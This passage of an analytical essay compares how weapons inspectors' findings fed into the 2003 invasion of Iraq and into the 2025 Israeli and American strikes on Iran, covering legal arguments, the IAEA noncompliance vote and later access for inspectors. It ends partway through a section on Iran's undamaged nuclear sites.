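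The British government changed the wording again in its letter to the Security Council when the invasion began. Greenstock (2003), in *Letter dated 20 March 2003*, wrote that in Resolution 1441 the Council had reiterated that "Iraq's possession of weapons of mass destruction" was a threat to peace. In the resolution, the Council had named Iraq's "non-compliance" and its "proliferation" of such weapons as threats, and had not used the word "possession". The Council had sent inspectors to find out what, if anything, Iraq still had, though one could argue that proliferation implies possession.

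After the invasion the United States searched Iraq with its own experts. Iraq had no arsenal, and David Kay, who led the search at first, told Congress that "we were all wrong", as Braut-Hegghammer (2023) recalled in a lecture at Oxford. Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and closed the programmes soon afterwards, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center notice for one of her seminars. Saddam had therefore done roughly what Blair called absurd, though he had done it twelve years before the invasion. Over the next few years American troops found several thousand chemical shells, rockets and bombs from before 1991, many of them corroded. These show that Iraq's accounts were incomplete, as Blix had suspected, but they were leftovers, not the stockpile Blair had described.

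### The clusters document

Blix's staff compiled UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a 173-page working paper. Diplomats called it the clusters document because it sorted the open issues into groups. Each group ended with steps Iraq could take to settle it, and Blix suggested that the Council could measure Iraq's cooperation by how many issues it settled.

British officials did not want the Security Council to see the inspectors' document at first. The Iraq Inquiry found correspondence in which they hoped it could be "played into the long grass". They worried that other governments would turn it into a set of tests for Iraq, drawing attention to a period well after the decision that London and Washington expected in mid-March. France, Germany and Russia pressed for its release.

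Once it was clear that the document would be published, the officials looked for a way to use it. On 4 March Matthew Rycroft, one of Blair's private secretaries, advised him that "we need to turn Blix's 'clusters' document to our advantage" at the coming Council meeting. Blair asked for more information. Nicholas Cannon, another aide, replied that the paper was "rather historical", since most of it came from UNSCOM's work, but that its UN origin gave it "more credibility than products of potential belligerents". Cannon wanted others to see it as a record of Iraq's past failures rather than a set of tasks still ahead. He also warned that the number of questions in it would let Iraq reasonably ask for more time.

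In an analysis sent to every Cabinet minister on 6 March, the Foreign Office counted more than 100 specific actions in the draft and called it a "catalogue of Iraqi intransigence". According to the Iraq Inquiry, Straw called the document a "chilling" account of twelve years of non-compliance the next day. Powell told the Council that he had found nearly 30 cases in it where Iraq had refused to give credible evidence, and 17 where inspectors had uncovered evidence against Iraq's claims.

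Britain and the United States could cite many real examples of Iraqi deceit from UNMOVIC's document. But most of them dated from the 1990s, and Blix told the Council that the document contained much less about the years after 1998 because there was so little information. The document was therefore weak evidence of what Iraq had in 2003, which mattered most in deciding whether Iraq was dangerous. UNMOVIC had compiled it to show Iraq how to comply, but the two governments presented it as proof that Iraq would never comply.

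### Who decided that Iraq was in further breach

On 3 February a Labour MP, Ian Lucas, asked Blair to confirm that he would support war only if the inspectors certified a continuing breach. Blair said this was exactly his position, and that Britain had put the inspectors there "so that the inspectors can make those findings a fact". Three days later he said he would go to war without a second resolution only if the inspectors said they could not do their work and a Council member used its veto unreasonably.

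According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told British diplomats that UNMOVIC should not "grade" Iraq's cooperation, because that was the Security Council's responsibility. On 6 March, however, he told Straw privately that Iraq was not cooperating fully overall, and that he did not doubt its ability to restart production of some agents, though his inspectors had found little. He also said three months was "not fully satisfactory" as a proper trial of inspections, but again left the decision to the Council.

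The Security Council also did not find that Iraq had failed its final opportunity to comply. On 7 March Britain, the United States and Spain tabled a draft resolution under which Iraq would have failed unless the Council decided by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. Kieran Prendergast, a senior UN official, had told Straw the day before that this reversed the veto. A single permanent member could have blocked a finding that Iraq had complied, and war would have followed. The draft also required Iraq to be "yielding possession" of all banned weapons and of information about those it had already destroyed. Iraq had no stockpile to yield, so it could have met this requirement only with records that it had mostly failed to produce for twelve years. France, Russia and China opposed a resolution authorising force, and the sponsors never brought the draft to a vote.

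That left the British government to make the finding for itself. On 7 March Goldsmith advised Blair that the safest course was a second resolution. He thought there was "a reasonable case" that war would be lawful without one, but he was not confident that a court would agree. The head of the armed forces asked for a clear answer, as did the Treasury Solicitor on behalf of the civil service. On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful, provided there was strong evidence that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. The next day his office wrote to Blair's to ask whether the prime minister was satisfied that Iraq had committed further breaches. Rycroft replied on 15 March that this was Blair's "unequivocal view". As the Inquiry quotes the letter, it gave no supporting facts and only restated paragraph 4.

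The Inquiry criticised how Blair concluded that Iraq was in breach, but did not decide whether he was right. It found that senior ministers should have considered the question on the basis of formal advice, and that the Cabinet should have received Goldsmith's advice of 7 March, with the arguments on both sides. The Cabinet saw only a short public statement of the legal position, which did not explain why Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity.

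Some of the material in Blix's reports, such as the missing table and the slow start, could have supported a finding of further breach. A majority of the Council might have accepted that finding and still preferred several more months of inspections to an invasion. When Blair made the finding himself, he took the decisions about breach and invasion away from the Council and from the inspectors he had promised to rely on.

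A report more favourable to Iraq probably would not have stopped the Americans. On 6 March Blair told President Ricardo Lagos of Chile that the Americans would go ahead without the UN if the Security Council asked them to wait until April or May. Blix wanted months more for inspections. Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, complained to Straw that the military build-up was setting the timetable. The reports may have mattered more to Britain, because Blair needed a legal argument and a majority in Parliament. Straw told Blix that if he reported Iraqi cooperation "the bunting would go up in London".

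*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, divides historians into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly to protect the United States from Iraq's supposed weapons and links with terrorists, the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American hegemony. If the first school is right, a convincing finding that Iraq had disarmed could have removed the main motive for the war. If the second is right, the finding would have removed a justification but not the motive.

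### The revived authority to use force

The two governments explained the invasion to the Council in letters of 20 March. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, set out the argument more fully in the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 20 March 2003* (2003):

1. In Resolution 678 of 1990, the Council authorised states to use force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait, and to restore peace in the area.
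2. In Resolution 687 of 1991, it made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire.
3. A material breach of that condition removes the basis of the ceasefire and revives the authority to use force.
4. In Resolution 1441, the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final opportunity.
5. Iraq committed further violations, so states could use force under Resolution 678.

Negroponte cited a precedent from January 1993, when the UN Secretary-General publicly accepted that coalition forces had a mandate to strike Iraq after a breach. He also wrote that the invasion was necessary to defend the United States, but he did not invoke Article 51, claim that an Iraqi attack was imminent, or cite any inspectors' report. Greenstock's shorter letter mentioned Iraq's "long history of non-cooperation" with UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the IAEA, and said that military action came only when it was clear that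 there was "no other way of achieving compliance". Thirteen days earlier, Blix had described another way to achieve compliance, and ElBaradei had reported that Iraq was being forthcoming.

Critics dispute several steps of the argument, and some object to its use of Resolution 678. In that 1990 resolution, the Council authorised force to uphold its first resolution on Kuwait and "all relevant resolutions subsequent to" it. Supporters of the war counted the ceasefire resolution among these. Critics reply that the Council could hardly have authorised states to enforce demands it had not yet made.

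Others object to the third step, arguing that only the Council could declare the ceasefire over because it had laid down the terms. The Council had put its own arrangement in place of an ordinary armistice, in which one side may resume fighting if the other seriously breaks the terms, and it had kept the matter on its agenda ever since.

The hardest dispute was over what had to happen after Resolution 1441, and Goldsmith himself thought a court might well decide against Britain on this point. If a further breach automatically revived the authority to use force, the Council had little reason to receive reports "for assessment" and meet to consider them. Britain replied that Council members had agreed to "consider" the situation and could easily have written "decide" if they had meant that. This is true, but the Council also would not have adopted a text that openly left the decision to each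 member. The Charter bans force unless an exception applies, so a government that wants to use force should have to show clear permission. Resolution 1441 did not give clear permission, since France and Britain had accepted it because they could read it differently.

Even if the authority had revived, it is unclear what it permitted. Britain and the United States had used the same argument in 1998 to justify four days of bombing. In 2003 they used it to justify overthrowing Iraq's government and occupying the country, although Greenstock promised "the minimum measures necessary" to secure disarmament.

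The Inquiry gave no opinion on whether the war was legal, which it considered a matter for an international court. When Chilcot presented its report, he said the way the government had decided there was a legal basis was far from satisfactory. He also said that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented their judgements about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty.

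### Why Iraq did not come clean

If Iraq had destroyed its weapons, it had strong reason to prove it in 2002. Historians have studied why it failed to do so, using papers and recordings of meetings that the invading forces captured from Saddam's government. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders faced two bad choices. Revealing more about their past programmes would confirm that they had lied and make the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continuing to deny everything would also keep sanctions in place.

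The dilemma began in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer's Oxford lecture, which also drew on the private archives of Iraqi scientists and UN inspectors, described how Iraq's weapons scientists advised the government to admit everything because it could not hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what it believed foreigners already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment for a nuclear weapons programme out of a military base, and from then on few governments believed Iraqi denials.

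Iraq then destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in secret and without inspectors present, so it could not prove they were gone. To tell the truth later, it would have had to admit to both the weapons and the concealment, with few documents to support the rest of its account. It was also hiding worse acts, including tests of chemical and biological agents on political prisoners. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogators that destroying the weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

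Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, puts more of the blame on the governments pressing Iraq. He argues that a threat works only if its target believes that compliance will bring relief. In his chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, he finds that Iraqi officials withheld information because they feared greater punishment if they revealed it. Tariq Aziz thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Some scholars also compare the inspectors' requests for lists of former weapons plants to requests for bombing targets. Pauly finds that this kind of explanation, in which the demands themselves threatened the regime, fits the years after 1998 best.

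Pauly finds no new evidence in the records for another common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his own population to think he still had weapons. After the war, American investigators concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons one day, mainly because he feared Iran. But that hope does not show that he was bluffing about having weapons in 2003, when Iraq was publicly insisting that it had none.

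By 2002 the Iraqi leadership had decided to give the inspectors what they asked for. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate, assuring them that the order was genuine and that refusal would mean war. Some employees still disobeyed and hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, either to sell them or to wait for the regime to fall. Pauly, summarising her argument, adds that subordinates feared Saddam's anger if they made new disclosures, even authorised ones. Several of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no banned weapons. Blix had suspected that the government was deliberately placing documents in private homes, a natural conclusion in a dictatorship, but in some cases the owners may have been hiding them from the government too.

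These records are stronger evidence that fear discouraged cooperation than anything Iraq said in public, but they do not show that fear simply kept inspectors out. The threat of invasion got inspectors into Iraq. Blix, ElBaradei, Powell and the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, all gave outside pressure some credit for the access and concessions of early 2003. Fear discouraged disclosure, especially admissions of earlier lies, which the Americans could have quoted as grounds for war. Most of the direct evidence for this fear comes from 1991, when Iraqi leaders were worried about sanctions as well as attack. In 2002 and 2003, frightened leaders ordered more cooperation, but frightened or self-interested subordinates held back.

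The air force record shows why an official might have hesitated. Butler counted Iraq's refusal to hand it over against Iraq, and after Iraq did hand it over, Blair drew on its contents for his figure of 6,500 missing munitions. An accurate initial declaration might have prevented the discrepancy, but by 2002 it was too late to make one.

Iraq also could not be sure that full disclosure would prevent an attack. Straw told Blix that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up his weapons, and that President Bush would prefer this to war but "could not say this publicly". British intelligence analysts advised on 6 March that even if Saddam declared his weapons, he would aim to rebuild them eventually. Iraqi officials had some reason to fear making a confession if the governments threatening Iraq would have treated it as another trick.

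The UN flew its inspectors out on 18 March, with Iraq's help. Blix presented his programme for the remaining disarmament work to the Council the next day, as the war was beginning. On 22 April he briefed the Council on UNMOVIC's readiness to return (*Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, 2003). The United States used its own teams for the search, and UNMOVIC never resumed inspections in Iraq. Because the invasion had removed Iraq's government, no one could observe how the attack would have affected that government's later cooperation with inspectors.

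## Iran, June 2025: the noncompliance finding and the strikes

In 2003 Britain and the United States could at least claim to be reviving the Security Council's earlier authorisation of force against Iraq, but the Council had never authorised force against Iran. A state that bombed Iran in 2025 would therefore have to plead self-defence, and it could use the inspectors' work only as evidence of a threat or to win over other governments. Israel began bombing less than a day after the Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance, so many people saw the vote as a cause of the war or a pretext for it.

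### What the inspectors reported

On 21 November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment of any undeclared nuclear material in Iran, due by March 2025 or, at the latest, that spring. He responded on 31 May with the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025).

In 2019 and 2020 inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared: Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Grossi presented the report to the Board on 9 June (IAEA, 2025). He said that Iran had either not answered the Agency's questions about the particles or had given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to clean up the sites. The Agency now concluded that the three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

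In *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) describe the new detail on four sites. At Lavisan-Shian, Iranian scientists drilled and processed natural uranium metal in 2003 to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. The metal came from about ten kilograms that an Iranian laboratory had produced without declaring it, and the Agency still cannot account for some of that. At Marivan, Iran carried out explosive tests, four of them with full-scale hemispheres of the kind that compress a bomb's core. Inspectors believed it also planned a "cold test" of a complete device with no weapons-grade uranium inside, but they had no information on whether the test took place. Varamin was a pilot plant for converting uranium. Iran dismantled it in late 2003 and early 2004 and later kept equipment from it at Turquzabad,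 an open-air store in Tehran, until 2018. The Agency does not know where the equipment went after that.

All this was serious evidence that Iran had once worked on parts of a bomb and had hidden the work for two decades, but much weaker evidence about what it was doing in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that, in the same report, the Agency assessed that there were "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared structured programme. American intelligence agencies thought the same. Grossi nevertheless would not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. The two positions are compatible, because inspectors may see no sign of a secret programme when they cannot look in the right places. Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the Agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides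 to build one, and was openly discussing building more.

Governments worried most about Iran's highly enriched uranium, by then more than 400 kilograms, but it formed no part of the breach, and Grossi covered it in a separate report. Iran's mission to the IAEA said in its rebuttal of 3 June, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60 per cent and that the Agency was monitoring the stock. Both points were correct, though no other state without nuclear weapons was making uranium enriched to that level.

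The rest of the rebuttal was less convincing. Iran said that workers at Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate, that scavengers had torn down a building at Marivan for its iron, and that sabotage probably explained the uranium particles. It also complained that the Agency had based its conclusions about the sites entirely on Israeli documents, some of them forged. This complaint is partly fair. Israel had obtained Iran's nuclear archive by 2018, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Project?* (2025), and the Agency holds a complete copy. A government that gives inspectors intelligence and later cites their conclusions may partly be citing itself. But inspectors collected the particles themselves and used satellite images to track containers being moved at Turquzabad. As evidence of sabotage, Iran offered only "clues" that its own security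 services had found.

Albright and colleagues note that the Agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had also acquired confidential Agency documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask.

### The vote in Vienna

The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, GOV/2025/38. Nineteen governments voted in favour, three voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote (Jones, 2025, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*). The 19 votes were a majority of the whole Board, which was more than the rules required. Two days before the vote, Washington had asked eight governments that it thought persuadable to vote in favour or not to vote at all, Klein, Ferris and colleagues reported for CNN in *‘We fight or we die’*.

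The IAEA Board found Iran in breach for failing to cooperate. Its resolution cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to help inspectors fully and promptly with their questions about undeclared material and activities. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb or had diverted uranium to one. The resolution repeated many of the report's harsher conclusions but left out the assessment that there were no credible indications of a current secret programme. Grossi had also left that assessment out of his remarks on Iran three days earlier.

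In a joint statement that the UK government published, the sponsors said they were not yet referring Iran to the Security Council because they hoped it would take "this final opportunity" to cooperate, after which the Board could consider whether it had remedied the breach. Iran had less than a day to respond before Israel attacked. The Security Council had also offered Iraq a final opportunity in 2002, without settling who would decide when it was over.

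Some of the sponsors could also use the finding for a purpose unrelated to war, which was to seek the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, noted that a referral could open the way to "snapback", the procedure for restoring those sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) states that this procedure was available only until October 2025. Britain, France and Germany could still trigger it, so they had a reason to build their case that summer.

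People who accepted that Iran was in breach still disagreed about the timing. Before the vote, the Arms Control Association had warned against passing a resolution while American and Iranian negotiators were still talking. It expected Iran to treat a censure as a provocation and step up its nuclear work or reduce cooperation. The sponsors replied that Iran's legal duties could not depend on politics and that the resolution would "only strengthen" diplomacy. The association was right about Iran's reaction. On the day of the vote, Iran announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its underground plant at Fordow.

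Australia voted in favour. Its ambassador argued in *IAEA Board of Governors Statement* (Biggs, 2025) that failing to act on such a clear breach would undermine the whole non-proliferation system. This is a good reason to make a finding at some point, but the Board had been pressing Iran on these questions for years and could have waited for the round of talks due three days later.

### From the report to the ceasefire

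The vote came near the end of a separate diplomatic timetable. The United States and Iran had begun talks on 12 April, and President Donald Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal. Negotiators held a fifth round in Rome on 23 May, still divided over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, and planned a sixth in Muscat for 15 June. Most of the dates below come from Klein and colleagues and from Galbraith. The date of Trump's decision is less certain, because Freiberg, in *Trump finalized Iran attack plan last Wednesday*, takes it from an Israeli television report that named no sources.

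| 2025 | At the IAEA | Diplomacy and war |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May | Grossi sends his report to the Board | |
| 3 June | Iran circulates its rebuttal | |
| 9 June | Grossi presents the report | Israel's government decides on the operation; Trump asks Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, to stop talking about an attack |
| 10 June | Washington lobbies eight governments | |
| 11 June | | Washington moves to withdraw non-essential staff from Iraq, Bahrain and Kuwait |
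| 12 June | The Board finds Iran in noncompliance | Iran announces a new enrichment site |
| 13 June | Grossi briefs the Board on the strikes | Israel attacks; Iran fires back |
| 16 June | Emergency session on Israel's attack | |
| 18 June | | Trump reportedly decides to join |
| 22 June | | The United States bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan |
| 23 June | Emergency session on the American attack | Iran fires missiles at an American base in Qatar; Trump announces a ceasefire |
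| 24 June | | The war ends |

Israel's first wave involved more than 200 aircraft and about 100 targets, a senior UN official told the Security Council that afternoon (*9936th meeting*, 2025). The targets included air defences, military headquarters and the homes of commanders and nuclear scientists. Grossi reported at the same meeting that the strikes had destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz plant, where Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, along with its power supply. His inspectors were in the country at the time. Nine days later American bombers dropped "bunker buster" bombs, which explode deep underground, on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at Isfahan.

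The United States bombed three plants that Iran had declared, all of them under safeguards and open to inspectors. The noncompliance finding concerned four other sites, described in Grossi's report, that Iran had hidden and then abandoned or cleared.

### What the attackers told the Security Council

Israel explained its attack to the Security Council in a letter of about a thousand words, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025), which included one sentence on the noncompliance finding. Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, then added that Iran had responded to the finding by expanding "its enrichment and other activities to obtain nuclear weapons". Iran did respond defiantly by announcing the new enrichment site, but only hours before the bombing, far too late to have influenced the decision to attack. That Iran's purpose was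 to obtain weapons was Sa'ar's interpretation.

He relied much more on Israel's own intelligence. He wrote that it had confirmed in recent months that Iran was speeding up secret efforts to develop nuclear weapons, and he referred twice to an unspecified "critical development" in that work. This claim of a current weapons effort went well beyond anything in GOV/2025/25. He also cited the hundreds of missiles that Iran had fired at Israel in 2024, its plan to make 10,000 more within three years, the armed groups it supported around Israel, and its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction. He wrote that the attack was a last resort and used the last window of opportunity.

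Reporting only partly supports that claim. *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, found that American and Israeli agencies had both seen Iranian scientists return to research that could shorten the path to a crude bomb. Neither side concluded that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had ordered one. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, said there was never a "smoking gun" showing that the scientists had broken new ground on prohibited work. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli security official, called the dispute over Khamenei's decision hairsplitting because Iran had already come so close to a weapon. Another Israeli official feared that Iran might make the final dash to a bomb without Israel noticing. That fear was reasonable, but Sa'ar presented it in his letter as intelligence that the dash had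 begun.

In *Operation Rising Lion*, his public address on the first night of the strikes, Netanyahu (2025) mentioned neither the IAEA nor the previous day's vote. He said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons, and could have one within a year or even a few months. The Agency had measured a little over 400 kilograms, or about 45 kilograms per bomb, so his figure fits its measurements and may well come from them. Blair also used inspectors' numbers in 2003, but his figure of 6,500 munitions was a gap between two Iraqi documents. In Iran, inspectors had measured the uranium, though they had not found a current effort to make it into bombs.

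Other Israeli leaders argued that time was running out. Israel Katz, the defence minister, said that if Israel missed this moment it would have no way to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The JC reported that Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, spoke of a "point of no return". According to Jones, Israel also called on the world on 12 June to respond "decisively" to Iran's noncompliance. Klein and colleagues write that Israel cited the vote as one of its rationales for the strikes.

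More surprisingly, the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) did not mention the IAEA, its report or the finding, although the United States had co-written the resolution and lobbied for it. In the letter, Dorothy Shea wrote that the United States had acted in collective self-defence, meaning the defence of Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. She cited more than four decades of Iranian attacks and threats, and said that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. She argued that nobody could believe Iran's claims of peaceful intent because of the regime's "internal and external atrocities", but did not cite the more relevant evidence, some six years of unanswered questions about undeclared nuclear material.

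Shea probably had two reasons for leaving the finding out. A failure to answer inspectors' questions is not an armed attack, so citing it would have done little to support a claim of self-defence. And on 16 June McCoy Pitt, a State Department official, had assured the Board that its resolution was not "connected to Israel's actions in any way", according to JNS's *US says IAEA censure of Iran not tied to Israeli offensive*. If Shea had cited the resolution eleven days later as a reason for bombing, she would have embarrassed the governments that had voted for it.

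The legal case for the strikes was weak with or without the finding. Galbraith explains that the American claim depends on Israel's, since a state can join in another's self-defence only if that state is defending itself lawfully. If Israel argued that it was forestalling an imminent attack, it would have to show that the law allows this and that the threat met the traditionally strict test of imminence, which is hard when Netanyahu himself spoke of months or a year. Israel could instead argue that it had been in an armed conflict with Iran since their exchanges of fire in 2024, but the months of quiet since then and the scale of the June strikes raise doubts about whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations rejected both arguments in its *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). It argued that no armed attack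 had occurred, and cited International Court of Justice rulings from 1986 and 2003 that limit self-defence to a response to one. The letter does not address the missiles of 2024, but its argument is close to the strict reading of Article 51.

The Board's resolution was not "legal cover" for the attack, although Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* describes it that way. Neither Israel nor the United States claimed that it was. Israel's letter used the finding as minor evidence of a threat, and the American letter did not use it as evidence of one. Israel's argument relied more on Iran's stock of enriched uranium than on its noncompliance.

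### When Israel decided

Israel began planning the attack long before Grossi reported. According to Shih and colleagues, in the autumn of 2024 Netanyahu gave a general order to prepare, after Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and crippled Hezbollah, Iran's main ally. In a Hebrew address on 13 June 2025, he said he had authorised the operation in November 2024 and had first set it for April, according to Telangana Today's *Operation Rising Lion*. The Jerusalem Post describes a ten-hour conference of intelligence and air force officers at the end of that November, and an office of about 120 people who sorted the targets. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* reports that in January the army finalised its first plans for a broad air campaign.

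By March, senior officials were saying in private that Israel would strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States. One reason was that Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of the year. Trump delayed the plan by telling Netanyahu on 7 April that he would negotiate. On 26 May, five days before Grossi's report, Netanyahu told visiting members of Congress that Israel would attack and was not asking for permission.

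The Board commissioned the report in the same month that Netanyahu authorised the attack. It wanted the report by March if possible, shortly before the original date for the attack in April, so Israel could have expected to have a damning report in hand when it struck. But no Israeli account of the planning mentions this. Officials talk about air defences, Hezbollah, missiles and Trump.

A government can decide to attack for one reason and choose the date for another. Netanyahu said in a television interview that he had settled the timing only two weeks beforehand, which would be around when the report appeared. He could have taken the Board's vote into account, since analysts were already writing in early June that the four sponsors planned a resolution for its next meeting.

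Trump's deadline is the better-supported explanation for the timing. The BESA Center writes that Israel attacked the day after the 60 days ran out for political reasons, above all cooperation with Washington, and Trump told CNN that it was "day 61". An intelligence source told Euronews (2025) that Israel struck at the end of the negotiating period, once Trump had concluded that Iran would not give up enrichment. According to Shih and colleagues, the timing also depended partly on the risk that Iran would find the agents, drones and missile launchers Israel had hidden there.

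Eran Lerman, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, writes in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that the government made its decision on 9 June, three days before the vote, because of the deadlock in the talks and growing doubt that the Americans would bomb Iran themselves. He writes that Grossi's announcement "lent legitimacy to Israel's sense of urgency but did not produce it". His judgement deserves weight because he sympathises with the attack and would have little reason to play down an international finding that supported it.

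The evidence therefore best supports the view that Israel used the finding as political cover, though it provided little. The finding helped Israel present its attack as a response to a danger that an international body had recognised, but Israel had decided to attack months earlier and would very probably have done so even if the Board had adjourned without voting. There is little evidence that the vote also determined the date of the attack, apart from the one-day gap between them. Six days after the vote, when Israel had already been bombing Iran for five days, Trump reportedly decided to join.

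### The dispute over the Agency's role

Iran and Russia blamed the Agency and the governments on its Board. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* quotes Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, calling the IAEA and Grossi "fully responsible for this sordid state of affairs". Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council on 13 June that Western governments had stirred up tension that "encouraged Israel to take radical steps", most recently through the resolution. He also said the Agency's reports clearly stated that there were no proliferation risks. This was untrue, since Grossi had told the Board four days earlier that Iran's enriched uranium was of serious concern.

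During the war, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. Baghaei, the foreign ministry spokesman, replied that this came too late. He accused Grossi of obscuring the truth in a biased report that Western governments had used for their resolution and Israel had used as a pretext for war.

Baghaei was unfair to the report, because its assessment that there were no credible indications of a current programme had been available since 31 May, and the Arms Control Association quoted it before the vote. He had a stronger case about emphasis, since neither Grossi's remarks on Iran on 9 June nor the Board's resolution included that assessment. Anyone who followed only the speeches and the vote would have missed the sentence most favourable to Iran. Grossi could not have stopped the attack by reading it aloud, but Israel had threatened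 one for months, so he had reason to state the limits of his findings as prominently as the findings.

Iran changed its view of the report after the war started. On 3 June it had called the content, tone and scope "highly objectionable". On 27 June its mission in Vienna circulated a legal note, again titled *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which cited the same report as proof that Iran had committed no breach and had no weapons programme. Only the claim about a weapons programme has any basis. As RUSI points out, the Agency did not use the word noncompliance in the report, but it did describe some of Iran's conduct as "contrary to its obligations".

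In her RUSI commentary, Darya Dolzikova defends the Agency's staff more than its Board. She concedes that the charge that the Board acted politically may have some merit, because Western governments introduced the resolution, the vote was divided, and an earlier resolution had commissioned the report. She rejects the same charge against the report, whose concerns go back through several Directors General, although she had earlier criticised Grossi for going too far on certain questions. She adds that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking, and she doubts that even full transparency would have prevented the strikes. Alvira, who used to work in the Agency's safeguards department, argues that Iran was using the attacks as a smokescreen to avoid questions it had not answered. Even if both are right about Iran, that does not settle whether the Board chose the right time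 to act.

The Italian newspaper il manifesto global makes a stronger criticism on that point than Iran does. It argues that anyone could have foreseen that a vote at that moment would give Israel political legitimacy, though it finds it implausible that the war hinged on a few paragraphs in a resolution. The Americans were especially well placed to foresee this. According to Klein and colleagues, some US intelligence officials were receiving several updates a day on Israel's plans in the week before the Board voted, and the United States understood the targets and the order of the operation. American diplomats then sought votes for the resolution. This makes it hard to accept in full Pitt's assurance that the resolution and the attack were not connected "in any way", but it does not prove that Washington arranged the resolution to help the attack, and the diplomats may not have known what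 the intelligence officials knew.

There is little sign that inspections helped Israel find its targets. Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been publicly known for years. An Israeli official told Shih and colleagues that agents working inside Natanz and Fordow supplied much of what the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, knew about the programme, and that Israel had tracked the scientists to their homes. Inspection data could have added to this, but nobody has shown that it did.

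RUSI warns that the strikes could still persuade other governments that openness helps an enemy choose targets or justify an attack. It thinks the bombing of safeguarded plants does more to encourage this belief than anything Iran has said about the report. In its legal note, Iran asked what use safeguards were if states could replace them with force, and within a week it had passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

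## Iran since July 2025: what happened to inspections

The IAEA was the first to reduce inspections. Its inspectors stopped work when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all of them for their safety. In the last week of June, after the war had ended, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Of the 223 deputies present, 221 voted in favour, and President Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*.

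Before cooperating with inspectors again, Iran wanted guarantees that its nuclear sites and scientists would be safe and that it could go on enriching uranium at home. The first condition reflected a well-founded fear of attack, since Israel had apparently killed at least 14 of Iran's nuclear scientists. The second had nothing to do with safety. Iran had been demanding it from Washington before the war, so from the start it was using inspectors' access partly to bargain.

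Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He asked for a special report on what had become of the enriched uranium, and offered to discuss how inspectors might enter the bombed plants while taking account of Iran's security concerns. The Agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, and at the end of July it told Iran the check was overdue.

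### The undamaged sites

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. By the Agency's count, the June 2025 attacks left 13 of them undamaged, including three units of the Bushehr power station, and damaged eight. The last is an enrichment plant at Isfahan, whose condition the Agency does not know. Inspectors have not entered any of the eight damaged facilities or the Isfahan plant since the attacks. Their access to the other 13 has varied:

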